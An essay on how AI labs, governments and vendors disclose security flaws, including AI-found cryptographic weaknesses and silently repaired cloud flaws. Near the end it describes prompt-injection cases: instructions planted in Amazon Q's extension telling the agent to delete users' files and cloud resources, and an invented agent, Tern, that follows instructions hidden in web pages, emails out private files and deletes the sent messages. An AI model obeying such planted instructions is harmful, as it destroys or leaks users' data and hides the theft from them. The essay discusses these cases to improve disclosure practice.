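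NIST (2026) published its own statement at 17:33 Washington time that day. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, and promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. NIST named no weakened algorithm and did not link to the statement from its home page.

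On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

| Finding | Who heard first | Private review | What the public got |
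|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers, in June | Four to eight weeks | The attack, on 28 July |
| Lattice results | Members of CIRG on 16 November, and the US government | Two weeks from 16 November | The papers and the panel's verdict, on 30 November |
| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | The US government, on an undisclosed date | Unknown | A warning on 2 December and the finders' names on 5 December |

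Because the companies withhold the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the government warned people within days or waited months. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for spying. He offers no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could find out.

### What people made of the warning

Many readers thought the government had contradicted itself. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) contrasted the joint statement with the NSA's more urgent notice, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible if the attack is expensive today and likely to get cheaper. The joint statement was for the general public, while the NSA was addressing people who guard secrets that foreign governments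 would pay a lot to read. But an ordinary company had no easy way to tell which message applied to it.

Within hours, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption code, had a theory about which method the NSA had left unnamed. The agency had told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, which exclude most elliptic curves but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum ones.

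This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken the listed methods, and that none of them was approved for US national security systems anyway. So the NSA might have listed P-256 regardless of what the companies had found. Valsorda's better evidence is that the NSA dropped its old objection to combining post-quantum methods with elliptic curves, apparently because this was the quickest upgrade available.

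Other clues conflicted. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had attended a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves had a problem. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories. By Friday a blog post, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), had answered "No idea" to the question of how badly the curve was broken.

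Calling P-256 "broken" can mean very different things. The best known attack needs about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers might call P-256 broken if somebody cut that to 2^100, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. With a cut to 2^80, it would need two weeks. The public does not know whether either figure is close.

The guessing caused problems. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price jumped by about 3% around Saturday's statement and fell back by mid-afternoon, although the companies had not mentioned the elliptic curve that Bitcoin's signatures depend on. Soghoian worries more about a panicked upgrade of the whole internet, which could take important systems down without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000.

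### Whether the government withheld too much

The case for withholding the method is strong. No patch can fix the underlying mathematics, and many organisations will need years to replace the encryption. Publishing the method would give everyone a way to attack it long before most operators could switch. Two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones, and foreign laboratories could probably do similar work.

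The warning was also useful without the method, because people could act on it. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and read it once they have an attack. A hospital that needs its records to stay secret for 20 years and takes three years to switch encryption is already late if anyone will be able to break its current encryption within 23 years. Members of the public mostly need to keep automatic updates on. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

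Withholding the algorithm's name is harder to defend. If Valsorda guessed it correctly, the secret lasted less than a day, and attackers who follow cryptography closely learned about as much as they would have from an announcement. Ordinary operators heard conflicting rumours about whether RSA was a safe stopgap, and some of them are now hurrying to replace the wrong thing first if the guess was wrong. The government could have checked its guidance for clues to the algorithm before releasing it, as a finder can with a draft announcement.

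It could also have given a rough cost, such as "This attack would take a government years and hundreds of millions of dollars." If true, that statement would reveal little about the method, but a bank and a defence ministry could use it to judge how differently they should react. There may be reasons against this that outsiders can't see. For example, an expert might be able to infer from even a cost range which line of attack to pursue.

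Without such a figure, the best public clue to the urgency is what informed organisations are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems, depending on the function, and until 2035 for the rest. Technology companies can usually move faster than governments, so their earlier date doesn't prove that they are more worried. Still, an operator with long-lived secrets would be wise to follow the companies' schedule.

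The companies' joint statement is also slightly inconsistent with their recent conduct. It defended testing models on cryptography because this gives defenders time to act, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports their point that American labs are not the only ones doing this. Yet The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption, for fear of what a breakthrough would do to the internet. Stopping would prevent an accidental leak from OpenAI, but would leave someone else to find the next weakness.

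### Repairs that customers never hear about

Vendors of hosted services can make the opposite mistake by repairing a flaw on their own servers and telling nobody, which customers usually won't notice.

Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns a CVE to a security flaw in software it distributes, but not to one on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work, and it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI can still tell customers about flaws in other ways, but customers who follow CVE lists will not see most flaws in ChatGPT.

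Vendors have a reasonable argument for such rules. A CVE helps operators find out which machines need a patch. When the vendor has already repaired the only copy, operators have nothing to patch, and thousands of extra entries would make the urgent ones harder to spot. Publishing every server flaw might also discourage vendors from looking for them.

Repairing a flaw stops only future attacks. If the flaw exposed files last month, customers may need to change passwords that were in those files, tell the people affected or search their own records. Without a public record of the flaw, customers also can't compare how often two vendors have had serious flaws, and the next researcher can't learn from the mistake.

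An audit log is supposed to record which company files Microsoft's Copilot reads and for whom. In the summer of 2025, Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log might contain no record of the access. An employee about to leave for a competitor could read confidential documents this way without it appearing in the log.

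By Korman's account, he reported the flaw on 4 July and Microsoft finished fixing it on 17 August. Microsoft told him it would not issue a CVE because customers had nothing to install and it had rated the flaw "important", one step below the level at which it issues CVEs for cloud flaws. It also did not plan to notify customers. Korman published the story two days after the fix. Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the same weakness about a year earlier.

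Although customers had nothing to install, as Microsoft said, they did need to recheck any investigation that relied on the old logs, since it might have reached the wrong answer. A hospital that had told a regulator that nobody opened a patient's record would want to know that the log could not support that claim. One sentence in a notice to administrators would have been enough, and it would not have helped attackers once the repair was complete.

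Amazon had a different problem in July 2025 because Q, its coding assistant, ran on customers' own machines. An outsider used a poorly restricted access token to insert instructions into the source code of the Q extension for a popular code editor, telling the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations, and Amazon shipped the instructions in version 1.84.0.

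Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the instructions from running and that no customer resources were affected. It withdrew the version, released 1.85.0, issued a CVE and published a security bulletin. The cloud commentator Corey Quinn complained that the bad version had first disappeared from the download page without an explanation, and that the public learned about it from the news site 404 Media. Amazon was right to remove the version at once, but that didn't help people who already had it. They needed to know which version to delete, even if Amazon was confident it was harmless.

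Vendors would do better to notify customers whenever the news would change what those customers do, not only when they have to install something. If attackers could have taken data, a record is wrong or a password may have leaked, the vendor should tell the affected customers, whether or not the flaw has a CVE. It can skip the notice if its logs are complete enough to show that nobody exploited the flaw.

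### A first-day warning and its correction

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, so a vendor should make the first one easy to correct. The following example continues the case of the AI agent that emailed out private files. The agent is called Tern here, and all the details are invented.

> **Monday 7 December, 16:00 Irish time**<br>
> Thieves have used a flaw in Tern, our AI agent, to steal files from some customers. At 11:00 today we switched off Tern's access to email, which stops the method we have seen, but the flaw is still there. We do not yet know how many people lost files or when the thefts began. If you ever connected Tern to your email, please take these steps today, even if we have not contacted you. Disconnect private files under Settings, then Connections. Look in your sent mail for messages you did not write. Change any password stored in a file that Tern could open. You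 do not need to install anything. We will post an update on this page by 12:00 on Wednesday, even if we have nothing new.

By Wednesday, the engineers have read most of the logs and discovered that part of this advice was wrong.

> Wednesday 9 December, 12:00 Irish time
> <br>This corrects our advice on Monday to look in your sent mail, which can miss a theft because Tern sometimes deleted the message after sending it. Even if you found nothing on Monday, please check Settings, then Activity, which lists every file Tern has opened since 1 November. So far we have found 212 customers who lost files, the first on 27 November, and we have written to all of them. Our logs begin on 1 November, so we cannot rule out earlier thefts. The thieves hid instructions in web pages, and Tern followed them when customers asked it to read those pages. Email access will stay off until we have made Tern ask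 you before it writes to a new address and have tested that change. Our next update will be on Friday at 12:00.

The Monday version leaves out the web pages because other companies' agents may have the same weakness, and the company needs time to tell those companies. The omission doesn't hurt users, because the advice is the same either way. The company also avoids writing that it has "no evidence" of wider theft, because on the first day that would only mean nobody has looked yet.

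Wednesday's notice opens with the correction and restates the advice that was wrong, so that people who followed it know they have to act again. The notice should go to everyone who received Monday's warning, including people who checked their sent mail, found nothing and stopped worrying.
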